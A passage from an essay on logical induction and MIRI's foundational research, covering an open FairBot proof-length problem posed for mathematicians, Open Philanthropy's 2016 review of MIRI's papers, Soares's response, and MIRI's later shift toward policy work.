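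Corfield was less sure. He thought that one of the most interesting questions in the field was what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture, and that analogy was central to the answer. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the paper, replied that a logical inductor does learn from some analogies. Suppose a program can quickly list two series of hard statements, and the n-th statements in each are usually both true or both false. The inductor's prices for one series will then come to reflect its prices for the other. Mike Shulman doubted that many of the analogies mathematicians use can be put in this form. Yuan thought that how people use analogies is largely a matter for cognitive science, whereas the theory concerns how an ideal mathematician with limited computing power ought to reason. If he is right, logical induction will not explain much about actual mathematicians,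 which may disappoint newcomers who hope it will.

A second attraction is that many of the open questions could be answered by proving a theorem. The first problem in Levine's invitation concerns FairBot, the program that cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will. Suppose a proof of k symbols shows that if a statement S has a proof, then S is true. Löb's theorem guarantees that S has a proof, and Levine asks for a bound on the length of the shortest one. The bound should grow like a power of k and have explicit constants, because it would show how long two FairBots must search before they cooperate. A newcomer could start by choosing a weak proof system and two particular programs, then using a computer to find the smallest search limit at which they cooperate.

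Levine's invitation, dated 13 September 2026, is for mathematicians with no experience of AI safety. Each section covers a different area of mathematics, so readers can go straight to their own, and ends with an open problem. The problems come from a public collection that accepts solutions and new questions. Someone who knows logic could start on the FairBot problem without learning how neural networks work.

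He asks them mainly because people are handing decisions to AI systems they do not understand. He wants mathematicians to help define and measure three properties: whether people can understand how a system represents things, whether they can adjust its behaviour predictably, and whether it deals well with people and other systems. Logical uncertainty is relevant to the third, because a program may have to act before it can prove what another program will do. This use is plausible, but the problem he sets at the end of that section is about the length of proofs, and solving it would not provide any probabilities.

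### How reviewers and funders judged the work

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, which funds research on risks from AI, examined MIRI's work unusually closely. MIRI chose five of its recent results for the assessment, four about logical uncertainty. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part in the review, and a staff member spent about 100 hours studying how the research might make AI safer. The outside academics did not see logical induction, a then-unpublished result that MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep confidential.

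MIRI (2016) itself described the reviews as "generally negative". One reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" saw no reason for a limited decision-maker to care about the paper's conditions, and objected that its algorithm takes doubly exponential time. Another wanted natural examples in which the new method gives sensible probabilities and older ones do not. An adviser argued that a system can be safe without detecting every pattern, provided it is suitably unsure about what it has missed. The paper's definition does not ensure this, because it allows a system to be certain of an unproved statement as long as it later corrects itself.

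Two reviewers of the paper on delayed results disagreed about how hard its main results were to derive. One thought a competent graduate student could do it in a day or two. The other, who had found gaps in the proofs, estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write out a correct argument.

Overall, Open Philanthropy compared the work to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. Its advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years. The advisers' doubt is harder to dismiss now, because today's leading AI systems use deep learning. Developers train these systems on data rather than programming them to follow a chosen theory of good reasoning.

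Soares (2016), writing as MIRI's director in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed with critics that the lack of natural examples was a weakness and said that neither of the two papers on logical uncertainty was very compelling on its own. He thought they mattered because attempts to combine them had led to logical induction. He considered even a doubly exponential algorithm progress, since existing accounts of ideal reasoning were uncomputable and he was not looking for practical algorithms. He answered the objection that real systems will rely on rules of thumb by arguing that a rule of thumb will probably not work well if the ideal it approximates would fail.

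This is a reasonable defence of studying ideal reasoners, but it doesn't show that logical induction is the ideal that useful systems approximate. Soares traced his disagreement with the advisers mainly to two other questions, which a better theorem about logical uncertainty would not settle: how hard it is to make advanced AI safe without understanding the principles of its reasoning, and whether basic research can influence what kind of AI people build first.

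The reviews are also weaker evidence than they may appear. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they had too little time to discuss the ideas, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that few people were clearly qualified to judge them. But Open Philanthropy (2017) reported that a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had reviewed logical induction very positively, and it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years largely because of that review. Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical on balance, and there was no agreed test of success to settle the dispute.

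### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI had begun to broaden its research before logical induction appeared. In May 2016 it announced a second research agenda, on systems descended from current machine learning, alongside its work on the foundations of reasoning. In November 2018 it described further directions, whose results it would keep private by default, and in 2020 it reported that this effort had largely failed. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought technical work was very unlikely to make advanced AI safe in time. Its researchers on the foundations of reasoning left later that year.

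MIRI based its 2024 decision on a forecast about AI and did not claim to have found a mistake in the theory. The decision therefore gives mathematicians who find the questions interesting no reason to avoid them. It matters much more to someone who wants to make AI safer, because the organisation that had done most to promote this research for that purpose no longer expected it to be ready soon enough. Levine still recruits mathematicians, but he also writes that until there is a sound science of AI, the safest course may be not to build superhuman systems. Slow theoretical work would be more likely to be useful if governments slowed the development of such systems.
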